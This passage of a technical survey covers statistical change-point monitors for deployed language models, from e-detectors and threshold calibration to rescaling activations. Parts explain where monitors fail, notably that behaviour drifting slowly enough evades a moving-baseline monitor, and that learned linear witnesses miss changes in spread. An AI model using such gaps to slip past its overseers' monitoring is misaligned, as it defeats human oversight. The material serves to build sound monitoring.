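$$\frac1\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\tau] = \mathrm{ARL}.$$

If there is a nonzero probability that the alarm never comes, the ARL is infinite and the bound still holds. The argument uses no large-sample approximation and doesn't require independent observations.

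To build an e-detector, imagine a bettor who stakes one new unit of money before every observation, as in the earlier proof for the CUSUM. Before observation $t$, the bettor holds the new unit plus the total $M_{t-1}$ left from earlier stakes, and bets a fraction $\lambda_t$ of it. The bet pays a return $r_t$ per unit, which may be negative. Hence

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

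The bettor may use all earlier data to choose the bet and the fraction, as long as the factor $1+\lambda_t r_t$ stays positive and the expected return given the past is zero or less when nothing has changed. The expected value of $M_t$ given the past is then at most $1 + M_{t-1}$. Under any such strategy, $M_t$ grows on average by at most one per observation, so its expected value at a stopping time is at most the expected number of observations.

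If every return is exactly zero, $M_t = t$ and the alarm comes at observation $1/\alpha$, so the bound can be tight. After a change, winnings compound. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a target ARL of 1,000, the alarm comes after 35 observations if every return is 0.3 and after 131 if every return is 0.05.

When $1+\lambda_t r_t$ is the likelihood ratio, the recursion is the classical Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Replacing $1 + M_{t-1}$ with $\max(1, M_{t-1})$ keeps only the best single stake and gives a CUSUM. Shin and colleagues prefer the sum when the only available threshold is $1/\alpha$, because the sum reaches it no later than the maximum does. They also describe a version in which the starting stakes total at most one unit. This version limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most $\alpha$, but its delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

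The running example applies an e-detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers' points difference per game. The test requires only that the average was at most −1 before the change and that no difference exceeded 80 points, with no model of how the scores vary. At an ARL of at least 1,000 games, it signals an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so an operator can average e-detectors designed for different guesses about the change. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, notes that the number of guesses needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between the families of distributions before and after the change.

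### Learning the bet

For a stream of text, the hard part is to find a bet that is profitable after an unknown change but not before it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the bettor learn one. Before each observation, the bettor uses the stream so far to choose a witness function $\hat f_t$, expected to be larger after the change than before. The ideal return is $\hat f_t(X_t)$ minus the expected value of $\hat f_t$ when nothing has changed. Since nobody knows that expectation, they estimate it from a reference sample $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$:

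$$r_{m,t} = \hat f_t(X_t) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat f_t(Z_i).$$

The result is only an *asymptotic* e-detector. Zhou and colleagues prove that its ARL is at least $1/\alpha$ in the limit as $m$ grows, under these assumptions:

- When nothing has changed, the stream and the reference sample are independent draws from one distribution.
- The bettor never uses the reference sample to choose the witness function.
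- The witness functions lie between $-B$ and $B$, and $\lambda_t$ is at most $1/(2B)$.
- The witness functions come from a class simple enough for sample averages to approach their expectations uniformly across it.
- The alarm times are uniformly integrable, which roughly means that very late alarms do not dominate the average. If the expected alarm time grows without limit instead, the ARL requirement holds trivially.

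The proof gives no rate of convergence, so the support for using a small reference sample comes from simulations. The ARL was above its target in nearly every simulated setting with $m = 30$, but fell below a target of 10,000 with $m = 10$.

An average run length taken over many reference samples can hide early false alarms with some of them. Suppose a fixed witness function has a standard deviation of 0.22, as in one of the simulations. The average of 30 reference values then has a standard error of about 0.04. If that average is 0.04 too low, returns are 0.04 too high on average, and with $\lambda=0.5$ the expected total reaches 1,000 after about 150 observations. An error in the other direction produces very long runs, which raise the average run length. However, Zhou and colleagues report that, at a target of 300, alarm times with $m=30$ were distributed much like those of a detector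 that used the exact expectation. With a higher target, the error has longer to compound, and a larger reference sample is an easy precaution when it only requires computing more embeddings.

They tested two main ways of learning the witness. The embedding version first guesses the change point, choosing the split $s$ that maximises

$$\frac{(s-1)(t-s+1)}{t}\left\|\bar x_{1:(s-1)} - \bar x_{s:t}\right\|^2,$$

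where each $\bar x$ is the average embedding over a stretch and $t$ is the number of observations so far. It then fits a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to tell the earlier stretch from the later one. That probability is the witness function.

The concept version uses a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, to extract key phrases from each observation. It groups the phrases into topics, finds the topics whose frequency has changed most, and has the language model turn them into yes/no questions. The answers replace the embedding as input to the classifier. An ensemble averages the two e-detectors.

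### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

In the first two experiments, Zhou and colleagues created the shifts themselves. They raised the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambiance from 52% to 88%. In streams of bird photographs, they raised the share of birds with yellow bills from 17% to 64% and, in a separate test, the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. The comparison monitors used scores fixed in advance, such as distance from the average reference embedding or similarity to a written description of the shift.

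On the reviews, the concept version was the fastest of the practical monitors and only slightly slower than an oracle given the true difference between the average embeddings. It quickly found questions such as whether the review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor whose direction came from a text about ambiance was surprisingly slow, so knowing the topic of a shift is not enough to find its direction in embedding space. On the photographs, the ensemble was fastest and the concept version was second.

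The third experiment used records from a real deployment at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts clinical notes and clinicians edit them. Each observation was the set of edits to one rheumatology note, and the change was a known update to the vendor's model on 25 February 2026. The data covered 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after.

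Every adaptive monitor detected the update sooner than every fixed one. The ensemble and the embedding version were the fastest here, probably because the update changed the overall structure and length of the drafts, which a few yes/no questions capture poorly. The questions were more useful for explaining the change. The share of notes with a "yes", averaged over the 46 learned questions about unneeded content, fell from 79% to 60%. Rheumatologists had independently reported better-organised drafts with less unnecessary material.

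This experiment is closer to practice than the tests with injected shifts, but it is not a live trial. Each stream consisted of notes drawn at random from before the update, followed by notes drawn at random from after it, which removes gradual drift and dependence between neighbouring notes. Zhou and colleagues checked false alarms on unchanged streams of reviews and photographs, but not on clinical notes. They ran those checks only for the versions without a language model. They argue that the same guarantee covers the concept version because the language model affects only which features are chosen. A typical clinical stream cost \$13.59 in language-model fees, compared with \$2.26 for the reviews.

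### What a linear witness misses

All of these shifts change how often something appears, and therefore change an average. Zhou and colleagues report no experiment in which only the spread changes. The embedding version of the method locates the change point by the gap between two averages, so if the embeddings scatter more widely around the same centre, that gap is only noise and the chosen split is arbitrary.

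Even the correct split would not help. When a logistic regression starts from zero weights and both groups count equally, as they do here, the slope of its loss in any direction is proportional to the difference between the group means in that direction. The loss is convex, so if the means are equal, zero weights are the best fit. The classifier then gives every observation the same probability, the return is zero, and $M_t$ grows by one unit per observation, as it would without a change. With finite data the weights are not exactly zero, but they fit noise and the return is still zero on average. The same reasoning applies to a narrowing, a rotation or any other change that leaves the mean vector unchanged.

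The classifier can detect a widening of the distribution if it also receives each observation's squared distance from a fixed centre, because the widening shifts the mean of that feature. Squared coordinates would show which variances changed, and products of coordinates would show a rotation, but these features would require fitting many more weights. The centre must come from earlier stream data or a separate sample, because the witness function must not depend on the reference sample.

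For embeddings rescaled to length 1, the squared distance from a centre $c$ adds nothing, since

$$\|x-c\|^2 = 1 + \|c\|^2 - 2\,c^\top x$$

is already linear in $x$. There the operator needs squares or products of coordinates, or the embeddings before rescaling.

Extra features can slow the detection of ordinary mean shifts, because they give the classifier more noise to fit. Averaging two e-detectors, one with the extra features and one without, limits that risk. The average reaches $1/\alpha$ if either total reaches $2/\alpha$. A total that grows by 15% per observation takes five more observations to reach $2/\alpha$ than to reach $1/\alpha$.

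The concept version can also miss changes in how similar observations are to one another, because each question concerns a single observation and the classifier responds to how often the answer is yes. If a model's stories become more alike, for example, the monitor can detect the change only if a particular theme becomes more or less common.

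## Setting the threshold and the false-alarm budget

An e-detector that raises the alarm at 1,000 has a guaranteed average run length (ARL) of at least 1,000 observations, so the operator can set the threshold equal to the target ARL. For most other tests, the operator has to decide what the threshold should guarantee and then find it. Publications use four different guarantees, and a figure such as 5% means something different in each.

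### Four promises about false alarms

Let $T$ be the number of observations until the first alarm in a stream that never changes. The examples assume a service with 100,000 responses a day.

| Promise | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per look | Each look raises an alarm with probability $\alpha$ | 5% per hourly look, about 1.2 false alarms a day |
| Fixed horizon | $P(T \le H) \le \alpha$ | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm in 30 days ($H$ = 3 million) |
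| Unlimited horizon | $P(T < \infty) \le \alpha$ | At most a 5% chance of ever raising one |
| ARL | $\mathbb{E}[T] \ge A$ | 30 days to a false alarm on average ($A$ = 3 million) |

An error rate per look converts exactly to an ARL only in special cases. *Novel semi-metrics for multivariate change point analysis and anomaly detection* (2019) describes a case where each look has probability $\alpha$ of raising an alarm given that no earlier look did, so the ARL is $1/\alpha$ looks. If a monitor instead applies one fixed threshold to overlapping windows, its false alarms cluster. The first cluster arrives later than $1/\alpha$ looks on average, by a factor that depends on the overlap.

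For many charts the wait for a false alarm is roughly exponential, so $P(T \le H) \approx 1 - e^{-H/\mathrm{ARL}}$. A monitor with an ARL of 30 days has a 63% chance of a false alarm in any given 30 days. Cutting that chance to 5% takes an ARL of about 585 days, or 58 million observations. The conversion fails when the waits are far from exponential. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) notes that two procedures can have the same ARL even if one's runs all end around the same time and the other usually stops early but occasionally runs for very long. For example, if half of all runs ended after 100 responses and the other half after about 6 million, the ARL would still be about 3 million.

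The unlimited-horizon guarantee is the strictest. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), a review, notes that it implies the fixed-horizon guarantee for every $H$ and an infinite ARL, while an ARL alone doesn't imply the unlimited-horizon guarantee. This strictness makes late changes harder to detect. If the monitor starts a new test at every observation $s$ and allows it a false-alarm probability of $\alpha/(s(s+1))$, the probabilities add up to $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ = 5%, a test that starts after 30 days then needs about 33 nats of evidence to raise an alarm, compared with about 15 for an ARL of 30 days.

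The ARL is the natural choice for a monitor that restarts from scratch after each alarm, because its reciprocal is the long-run rate of false alarms, which determines how much work investigators have. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett, 2026) proposes a useful alternative for teams that plan by the week: bounding the probability of any false alarm within a window of, say, 14 days, wherever the window falls. A fixed horizon suits a trial with an end date, such as the first month of a new release.

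### From observations to hours

Papers often set thresholds for an ARL of 500 or 1,000, which allows frequent false alarms in a high-volume stream. At 100,000 responses a day, an ARL of 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day, or one every 14 minutes. Limiting false alarms to one a month requires an ARL of 3 million.

That is 3,000 times as strict, but it only about doubles the minimum delay. By Lorden's bound, the minimum delay is proportional to $\ln(\mathrm{ARL})$, which rises from 6.9 to 14.9. For a change that provides 0.1 nats per response, the bound rises from 69 responses to 149, or from about one minute of traffic to just over two. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) proves a delay guarantee with the same logarithmic growth for a practical procedure. An operator with this much traffic seems to have little reason to accept an ARL of 1,000.

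The bound assumes that the test can keep collecting evidence, so a longer ARL often needs a longer window too.

### From a reference sample to a threshold

Setting the threshold begins with a reference sample, which should cover the expected mix of traffic and at least the daily and weekly cycles. The operator should set part of it aside for checking. The sample must also be free of changes. Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2025) give a retrospective test for this in *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics*. The test splits the sample at every possible point and compares the distances between observations on opposite sides of the split with the distances between observations on the same side.

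Some tests have an analytic threshold. Tian and Safikhani (2024), in *Sequential Change Point Detection in High-dimensional Vector Auto-regressive Models*, monitor how each observation depends on earlier ones, using a statistic that is approximately normal when nothing has changed. They take the threshold from the normal distribution, so they need no simulation. Such approximations are weakest in the far tail. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 4.97 standard deviations once in 3 million draws. The squared length of a standard normal vector with 100 coordinates is fairly close to normal, yet it exceeds its mean by 4.97 standard deviations about once in 67,000 draws.

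Simulation can set the threshold without the approximation if the simulated streams resemble the real one. For a 5% false-alarm probability, the threshold is the value that the monitor's largest statistic exceeds in 5% of simulated streams without a change. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets the alarms on a language model's stream of decisions this way, so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raise one. This fixed-horizon guarantee holds only for streams of the simulated length.

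A test that takes the maximum over many possible splits needs a threshold calibrated on that maximum. In simulations for *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, thresholds set for one fixed split gave false-alarm rates of 4% to 6% at that split. Applying the same thresholds to the largest value over 73 possible splits raised the rates to between 30% and 51%. Calibrating on the maxima brought them back to 4% to 6%.

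A Bonferroni correction for the number of looks is too strict, because looks at overlapping data partly repeat one another. Martin and colleagues compared ways of setting the cut-off on ten normally distributed measurements a day, with a false-alarm target of 10% over 14 days. They based their own cut-off on the most extreme result in each of 1,000 simulated streams, whereas the Bonferroni correction divides the 10% by the 14 looks.

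| Cut-off | False alarms | Detection of a mean shift of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% per day, no adjustment | 26% | 81% |
| Bonferroni | 6% | 49% |
| Simulated extreme over the 14 days | 11% | 63% |

A permutation test instead sets its threshold by repeatedly shuffling the observed data and recomputing the statistic. If all orderings are equally likely when nothing has changed, this controls the false-alarm rate of a single test exactly. That guarantee doesn't cover the repeated tests used in monitoring, so the cut-off for each test has to come from simulated or resampled streams, as it does in Martin and colleagues' work.

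Long ARLs take a lot of computation to simulate. Measuring an ARL of 3 million from 1,000 complete runs takes about 3 billion observations. If the time to a false alarm is exponentially distributed, the operator can instead look for the threshold at which 5% of streams of 154,000 observations produce an alarm. A thousand such streams contain 154 million observations and produce about 50 alarms, which is enough to estimate the ARL to within about 14%.

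The last step is to run the monitor on the unchanged data kept aside. Thirty days without an alarm rules out only false-alarm rates above about three a month, at 95% confidence. A better check is to lower the threshold temporarily to the level meant to give an ARL of 10,000. The same 30 days should then produce about 300 alarms, and a count of 900 would show that the calibration is bad. The operator should report the count and its uncertainty along with the nominal ARL. This check does not test the tail between the lower threshold and the real one.

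### Resampling streams that depend on their own past

When no formula describes the stream, the bootstrap usually replaces simulation. It builds artificial streams by drawing from the reference sample. Drawing single observations at random destroys any dependence over time, as it did for the graph-spanning ratios. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring observations triples the variance of long averages, so a threshold from shuffled data is too low by a factor of about $\sqrt3$. At one fixed split, that alone raises the false-alarm probability from 5% to 26%.

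Block resampling draws stretches of consecutive observations, which preserves their order, and therefore their dependence, except where two blocks meet. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* tested a related scheme that shuffles whole blocks, using series of 120 observations with this correlation. The table also shows how much of the variance of long averages each block length preserves, calculated from the standard formula. The last column is for series with a shift of 0.85 standard deviations halfway through.

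| Block length | Variance preserved | False alarms (target 5%) | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 74% | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 87% | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| 15 | 91% | 5.5% | 40.6% |
| 20 | 93% | 4.5% | 22.0% |

The loss of power comes largely from the short series, which contains only six blocks of 20. A reference sample of 100,000 responses contains 1,000 blocks of 100, so an operator can use longer blocks. When the dependence lies within conversations, each whole conversation is a natural block. Daily cycles need blocks of at least a day, so a month of reference data provides only about 30 blocks.

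A bootstrap cannot produce an observation more extreme than those in the reference sample. This matters little for a statistic that adds up many observations, but a Shewhart chart depends on single extreme values, so it is safer to set its threshold from a fitted distribution.

### The Chu–Stinchcombe–White framework

Econometricians developed a different approach for series with limited stable history. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, pointed out that repeating a one-shot test whenever new data arrive will, with probability one, eventually signal a break that isn't there. This happens because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, a running sum divided by its standard deviation eventually crosses any fixed limit. They therefore proposed monitors whose limit grows over time so that the total probability of a false alarm stays near $\alpha$.

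The framework starts from a reference sample of $m$ observations with no change in it. In the simplest version, for one coordinate with standard deviation $\sigma$, the monitor raises an alarm at the $k$-th new observation if

$$\left|\sum_{i=m+1}^{m+k}(x_i - \bar x_{\text{ref}})\right| > c\,\sigma\sqrt m\left(1+\frac km\right).$$

For independent data, the sum on the left has variance $\sigma^2(k + k^2/m)$. The $k$ term comes from noise in the new observations, and the $k^2/m$ term comes from error in the reference average, which enters every term of the sum. Dividing the sum by $\sigma\sqrt m(1+k/m)$ gives it a variance of $k/(m+k)$, which stays below 1 however long monitoring lasts. For large $m$, the scaled sum behaves like Brownian motion run up to time $k/(m+k)$, and $c = 2.24$ keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5%. For dependent data, $\sigma^2$ must be the long-run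 variance.

*Closed-end* monitoring stops at a set time, and *open-end* monitoring has no set end. Gösmann and colleagues' high-dimensional monitor is closed-end, and Boniece and colleagues cover both. With 10,000 reference responses and 3 million to monitor, open-end monitoring needs almost the same $c$ as closed-end monitoring. The growing limit adds more delay. With the same reference set, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at the start of monitoring takes about 2,900 responses to detect. If the same shift comes after 100,000 unchanged responses, it takes about 32,000, because the sum still contains all the unchanged ones. A Page-type version, which takes the maximum over possible starting points as a CUSUM does, shortens the delay for such late changes.

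The guarantee holds in the limit as $m$ grows, and only if the reference sample is stable. Boniece and colleagues' version also assumes independent observations. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) applies the framework to deployed models that predict medical risk, monitoring the relation between patients' characteristics and outcomes.

### What a wrong baseline does to the promise

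An ordinary CUSUM has no $k^2/m$ term. It treats the estimated mean as exact, so any error in that mean enters every increment and accumulates. The next table uses Siegmund's approximation for a one-sided CUSUM on one normal coordinate, with the threshold set for an ARL of 3 million. It shows the actual ARL when the estimated mean is one standard error too low. About one reference sample in six gives an estimate at least that low.

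| Reference observations | CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 standard deviation | Designed for a shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 million | 0.2 million |
| 10,000 | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| 100,000 | 2.8 million | 2.3 million |

A monitor that is designed for small shifts and takes its baseline from 1,000 reference responses raises a false alarm every two days instead of the intended one a month. Restarting the monitor doesn't help, because every run uses the same faulty baseline.

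*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) finds the effect substantial even with 1,000 past observations and a target ARL of only 100. It also shows that adjusting the threshold until the ARL is right on average over all possible reference samples makes the problem worse. Unlucky samples give short runs, but lucky ones give extremely long runs that dominate the average, so the adjustment lowers the threshold.

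Gandy and Kvaløy's remedy guarantees the ARL for, say, 90% of reference samples. The operator resamples the reference data many times and computes a baseline from each resample. For each baseline, they find the threshold that gives the target ARL under the original reference data and subtract the threshold computed from the resample alone. The 90th percentile of these differences is the safety margin to add to the threshold. In Gandy and Kvaløy's simulations, this margin increased detection delay only modestly. Their basic version resamples single observations, so a dependent stream would need blocks here as well.

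Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, draw the same distinction for monitors that check a response while a model is writing it. They calibrate a threshold on labelled responses so that the false-alarm risk stays below a target, either on average over calibration samples or for all but a small fraction of them. With 100 safe calibration responses and a target of 5%, the rule for the average allows four false alarms in the calibration sample, while an exact binomial bound at 90% confidence would allow one. The guarantee applies to each response, so a 5% risk on 100,000 safe responses a day would still permit 5,000 daily false alarms.

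### Dividing the budget between tests

A monitor for both mean and spread runs several tests at once, and they share one false-alarm budget. Suppose an operator tests for a shift in the mean, an increase in spread and a decrease in spread, each with four window lengths, for a total of 12 tests. If the total false-alarm probability over 30 days is to be 6%, the Bonferroni rule gives each test 0.5%, and the total stays within 6% however the tests are related. If the budget is set as an ARL instead, the division is approximate, and one false alarm a month in total requires an ARL of about 36 million for each test. Each test then needs $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$ nats of evidence beyond the 14.9 that a single test would need, which raises the minimum delay by about 17%.

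That is a small loss compared with having no test for spread. The shares needn't be equal. A test with 1% of the budget needs 4.6 more nats of evidence than one with all of it, or about 31% more. An operator who thinks a narrowing is unlikely can give the test for it a small share and still detect a large narrowing quickly.

Bonferroni leaves part of the false-alarm budget unused when tests tend to raise false alarms together. Joint resampling avoids this by running all 12 tests on the same artificial streams. The operator converts each statistic to a tail probability, so that the tests are comparable, and records the smallest tail probability across all tests and times in each stream. The 6% quantile of these minima is the common cut-off. If the tests were perfectly correlated, each could use the full 6% budget.

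The gain from this depends on which tests are involved. The graph-spanning ratios for widening and narrowing are reciprocals, so they can't both raise an alarm at a single look, and their alarm probabilities add. With equal halves, the mean ratio hardly responds to a change in variance. Most of the gain therefore comes from the overlap between windows of different lengths, since the latest 200 responses include the latest 100.

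### Fixed or updated baselines

A fixed baseline goes out of date as traffic changes. If a monitor keeps comparing new data with an old reference sample, eventually all its alarms will be about those changes in traffic. An updated baseline, such as the average of the most recent responses, adjusts to these changes, but it also adjusts to harmful ones.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows both problems in a simulation. Five language-model agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the right answers to ten of the questions changed over time. A Shewhart chart tracked one number summarising the group's state. When its limits were fixed using steps 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned the new answers, although nothing was wrong. It raised few alarms when the limits were recomputed from the latest 200 steps.

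Helm and colleagues also prove, for independent observations, that after a lasting shift in the mean, the updated chart's alarm probability returns to its normal level once the window has filled with shifted data. A CUSUM that takes its baseline from a moving window has the same defect. Its increments also return to normal, so it accumulates evidence of the shift only while the window is filling.

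Suppose the mean shifts by exactly the $\delta$ standard deviations for which a CUSUM was designed. As post-shift observations fill the baseline window, the apparent shift shrinks linearly, and the CUSUM stops growing when they make up half the window. By then it has gained about $\delta^2 w/8$ nats, where $w$ is the window length. With a fixed baseline it would gain $\delta^2/2$ nats per observation, so the window must be at least four times as long as the fixed-baseline delay for the CUSUM to reach its threshold. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations and an ARL of 3 million, the minimum window is about 3,000 responses, or 43 minutes of traffic.

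A gradual change is harder to detect. If the mean drifts by 0.3 standard deviations a day, the moving average lags behind it by less than 0.005 standard deviations. If we ignore noise in the moving average, the same CUSUM's average wait for an alarm falls only from 30 days to 20, so nobody could tell the alarm from a false one. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would come within about ten hours. Helm and colleagues prove that anyone who changes a system's behaviour slowly enough can evade an updated baseline, and conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every such adversary.

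Boniece and colleagues offer a compromise that keeps the original reference sample and adds monitored observations once they are old enough. The baseline becomes more precise and moves more slowly than a moving average. They acknowledge that a weak change still enters the baseline if it goes undetected for long enough.

It is simpler to run two monitors. One uses a recent baseline to detect abrupt changes. The other compares each week's data with a fixed reference sample and triggers a review rather than an urgent alarm. False positives from both count toward the same false-alarm budget. The fixed sample should change only after someone has examined the drift and accepted it.

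Resetting the baseline after an alarm also calls for caution. When Martin and colleagues ran their method on smartphone data from 40 young people, each alarm started a new 14-day baseline. That makes sense for a patient whose routine has changed. For a deployed model, an automatic reset would leave shifts undetected while the monitor collected new data, and if the fault persisted, the faulty behaviour would become the new baseline.

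## Whether the tests carry over to activations and outputs

A threshold can be relied on to keep false alarms within budget only if the assumptions used to derive it hold. Most of the formulas so far need some combination of equal variances, normal tails, independent observations and a stable reference period, and streams from language models violate all four. An operator can correct for much of this, but usually by replacing a proved false-alarm rate with a measured one.

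### A few directions hold most of the variance

Operators who record activations usually record the *residual stream*, the vector a language model keeps for each token, to which every layer adds its output. The stream's effective dimension, which papers such as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) call the participation ratio, can be much smaller than its number of coordinates.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted how many principal components, the directions of greatest variance, account for 50–90% of the variance. One or two were enough at depths where a model has very large activations, but models without them, such as Llama-3-8B, needed hundreds. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looked only at what each layer adds to the residual stream and found that in Llama these additions cluster around 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions.

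*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) describes the activations of feed-forward blocks, one of the two main parts of each layer, by a power law in which the $k$-th largest variance is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is 1.5 or more, over 90% of the variance lies in the top tenth of the directions. For 4,096 directions, the effective dimension under this law is about 1,800 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 48 at $\alpha = 1$ and 5.5 at $\alpha = 1.5$. The number of coordinates is therefore a poor guide to how much noise a variance test can average out.

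Leong's study of safety classifiers gives a rough upper bound on the effective dimension of embeddings from two of them, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The embeddings have 4,096 and 3,584 coordinates respectively, but 32 principal components retained 82–91% of the variance. If 32 directions hold a share $s$ of the variance, the effective dimension is at most $32/s^2$, which here is between 39 and 48. Leong fitted the components to a few hundred texts, which exaggerates the leading directions' share of the variance, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

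Setting the threshold as if all directions were equal can cause many false alarms when the effective dimension is much lower. For example, suppose the graph-spanning ratio for variance is used with 30 observations in each half and a 2.5% threshold computed for 4,096 equal directions. If the effective dimension is 48, the test detects a widening in about 42% of unchanged windows. The effective dimension also has to be estimated from centred data. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the diversity of text embeddings, notes that the mean direction otherwise dominates the spectrum.

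Even with a correct threshold, a monitor of the total variance of hidden states responds mostly to the variety of contexts, which depends heavily on what users send. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, split the variance of hidden states in 14 models according to the next token in the text. In 13 of them, 79–91% of the variance was between positions with the same next token, and so reflected differences in context. Only 4–12% was between broad categories of token, so if that part alone doubled, the total would rise by just 4–12%.

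### Very large activations

A few coordinates of the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 open models on the same 5,000 texts and found maximum activations from about 100 to about 700,000. Of the 24 models in their main set, 20 had at least one *massive activation*, a value above 100 that is also more than 1,000 times the median size of the coordinates in the same vector.

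One reported activation vector in Qwen2.5-7B has a peak of 13,248 and a median coordinate magnitude of 5. If the other coordinates are roughly normal, the peak supplies about 99.9% of the vector's squared length, so a test based on squared distances between such vectors would effectively test only that coordinate. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that one sufficiently large token vector also pushes the effective rank of a sequence's activations towards one.

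These outlier values are predictable. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the properties of the token carrying them stay highly consistent across inputs and layers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that they usually appear in a fixed dimension at the start token, and that the outlier reappeared when the researchers gave the model a separate protected channel for its answer. An operator can find the affected positions and coordinates in the reference sample and record them separately.

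Leaving extremely large activations in the monitored data can cause false alarms even if those activations never change. Suppose the start token has a coordinate of 13,248 and the monitor averages activations over all tokens. That token adds about 132 to the average for a 100-token text but only about 66 for a 200-token text, while a typical coordinate is about 5. A change in text length would then look like a large change in both mean and variance.

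The list of exclusions applies only to one version of one model. Across four checkpoints of Ling-mini, the peak that Chen and colleagues report rose from 7,648 to 10,240 as training continued. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than comparable models that use all of them.

### Three ways to rescale

The usual repairs for unequal variances discard different things.

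| Repair | What it does | What it loses or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | Uses the reference covariance to give every direction variance 1 and remove correlation | Loses the relative size of directions |
| Principal components | Keeps only the leading directions | Loses any change in the others |
| Robust scaling | Divides each coordinate by its interquartile range | Loses the relative size of coordinates; leaves correlations and extreme values |

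Whitening restores the equal variances that the formulas assume, but it can hide a change in a dominant direction from a test that sums over all directions. In the earlier example with an effective dimension of 5, one direction had variance 79 and the other 99 each had variance 1. If the large variance doubles, the total rises by 44%, slightly above the correct threshold. After whitening, that direction's variance still doubles, but the total rises by only 1%.

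Whitening also needs a large reference sample. With $p$ coordinates and $m$ reference observations, the total variance of whitened new data from an unchanged normal distribution is about $1/(1-p/m)$ times its correct value. With 10,000 observations, the excess is 4% for 384 coordinates and 69% for 4,096. The observations used to fit the whitening show no such excess, so a monitor that compared new data with them would immediately report an increase in variance. Fitting the whitening on one part of the reference sample and comparing new data with another part avoids this, because the fitting error then inflates the variance of both equally.

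Principal components need less data because the monitor estimates only the leading directions. The squared length of the residual is a useful extra coordinate, since it can reveal a change in the combined variance of the discarded directions, though not which direction changed. Robust scaling prevents a few extreme values from setting a coordinate's scale, but it makes those values stand out even more, so it works best with clipping.

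### Heavy tails

The *kurtosis* of a coordinate is the average fourth power of its deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for distributions with heavier tails. The noise in an estimated variance grows with it, because

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\sigma^2) \approx \frac{(\kappa - 1)\,\sigma^4}{n}$$

for $n$ independent observations with kurtosis $\kappa$. With kurtosis 10 in place of 3, the factor $\kappa-1$ is 9 instead of 2, so the noise is $\sqrt{4.5}$, or about 2.1, times what normal theory predicts. A threshold meant to be 1.96 standard errors away is only 0.92 away, and a nominal 2.5% test raises a false alarm about 18% of the time. More data don't lower that rate, and neither do more coordinates with the same tails, because the noise and the threshold shrink in the same proportion.

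Kurtosis can be much higher in token-level data. For example, it is about 300 for a coordinate that is huge at the start of every 300-token response and near zero elsewhere. Averaging independent values lowers kurtosis, because the excess over 3 is divided by the number of values averaged. Averaging ten values lowers a kurtosis of 10 to 3.7 and the false-alarm rate to about 4.6%. Chen and colleagues recorded maxima and quantiles but not kurtosis, so an operator has to measure it on the summaries the monitor will use.

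Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) clip activations at their 5th and 95th percentiles before measuring correlations, so that a few very large coordinates do not dominate. A monitor can take the same percentiles from its reference sample and keep them fixed. On normally distributed data, clipping loses about 22% of the evidence for a small change in variance, which is acceptable if the real data have heavy tails.

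But clipping can remove the change an operator wants to find. When 5% of responses moved six standard deviations in one direction, the variance along that direction rose by 171% without clipping, but by only about 10% when values were clipped at their 5th and 95th percentiles. A sensible compromise is to clip for the variance test and separately count how many values fall outside the limits.

A monitor can replace each score with its rank among the reference scores, ignoring the distances between them. For independent continuous data, the rank has a known distribution however heavy the tails are. To test the spread of a vector, the monitor can rank its squared distance from a fixed centre. Ranks also limit how much evidence a single observation can add. One of Leong's detectors ranks each classifier score among 500 benign ones, and the most extreme score adds at most 2.7 nats towards a threshold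 of 6.9, so an alarm takes at least three observations.

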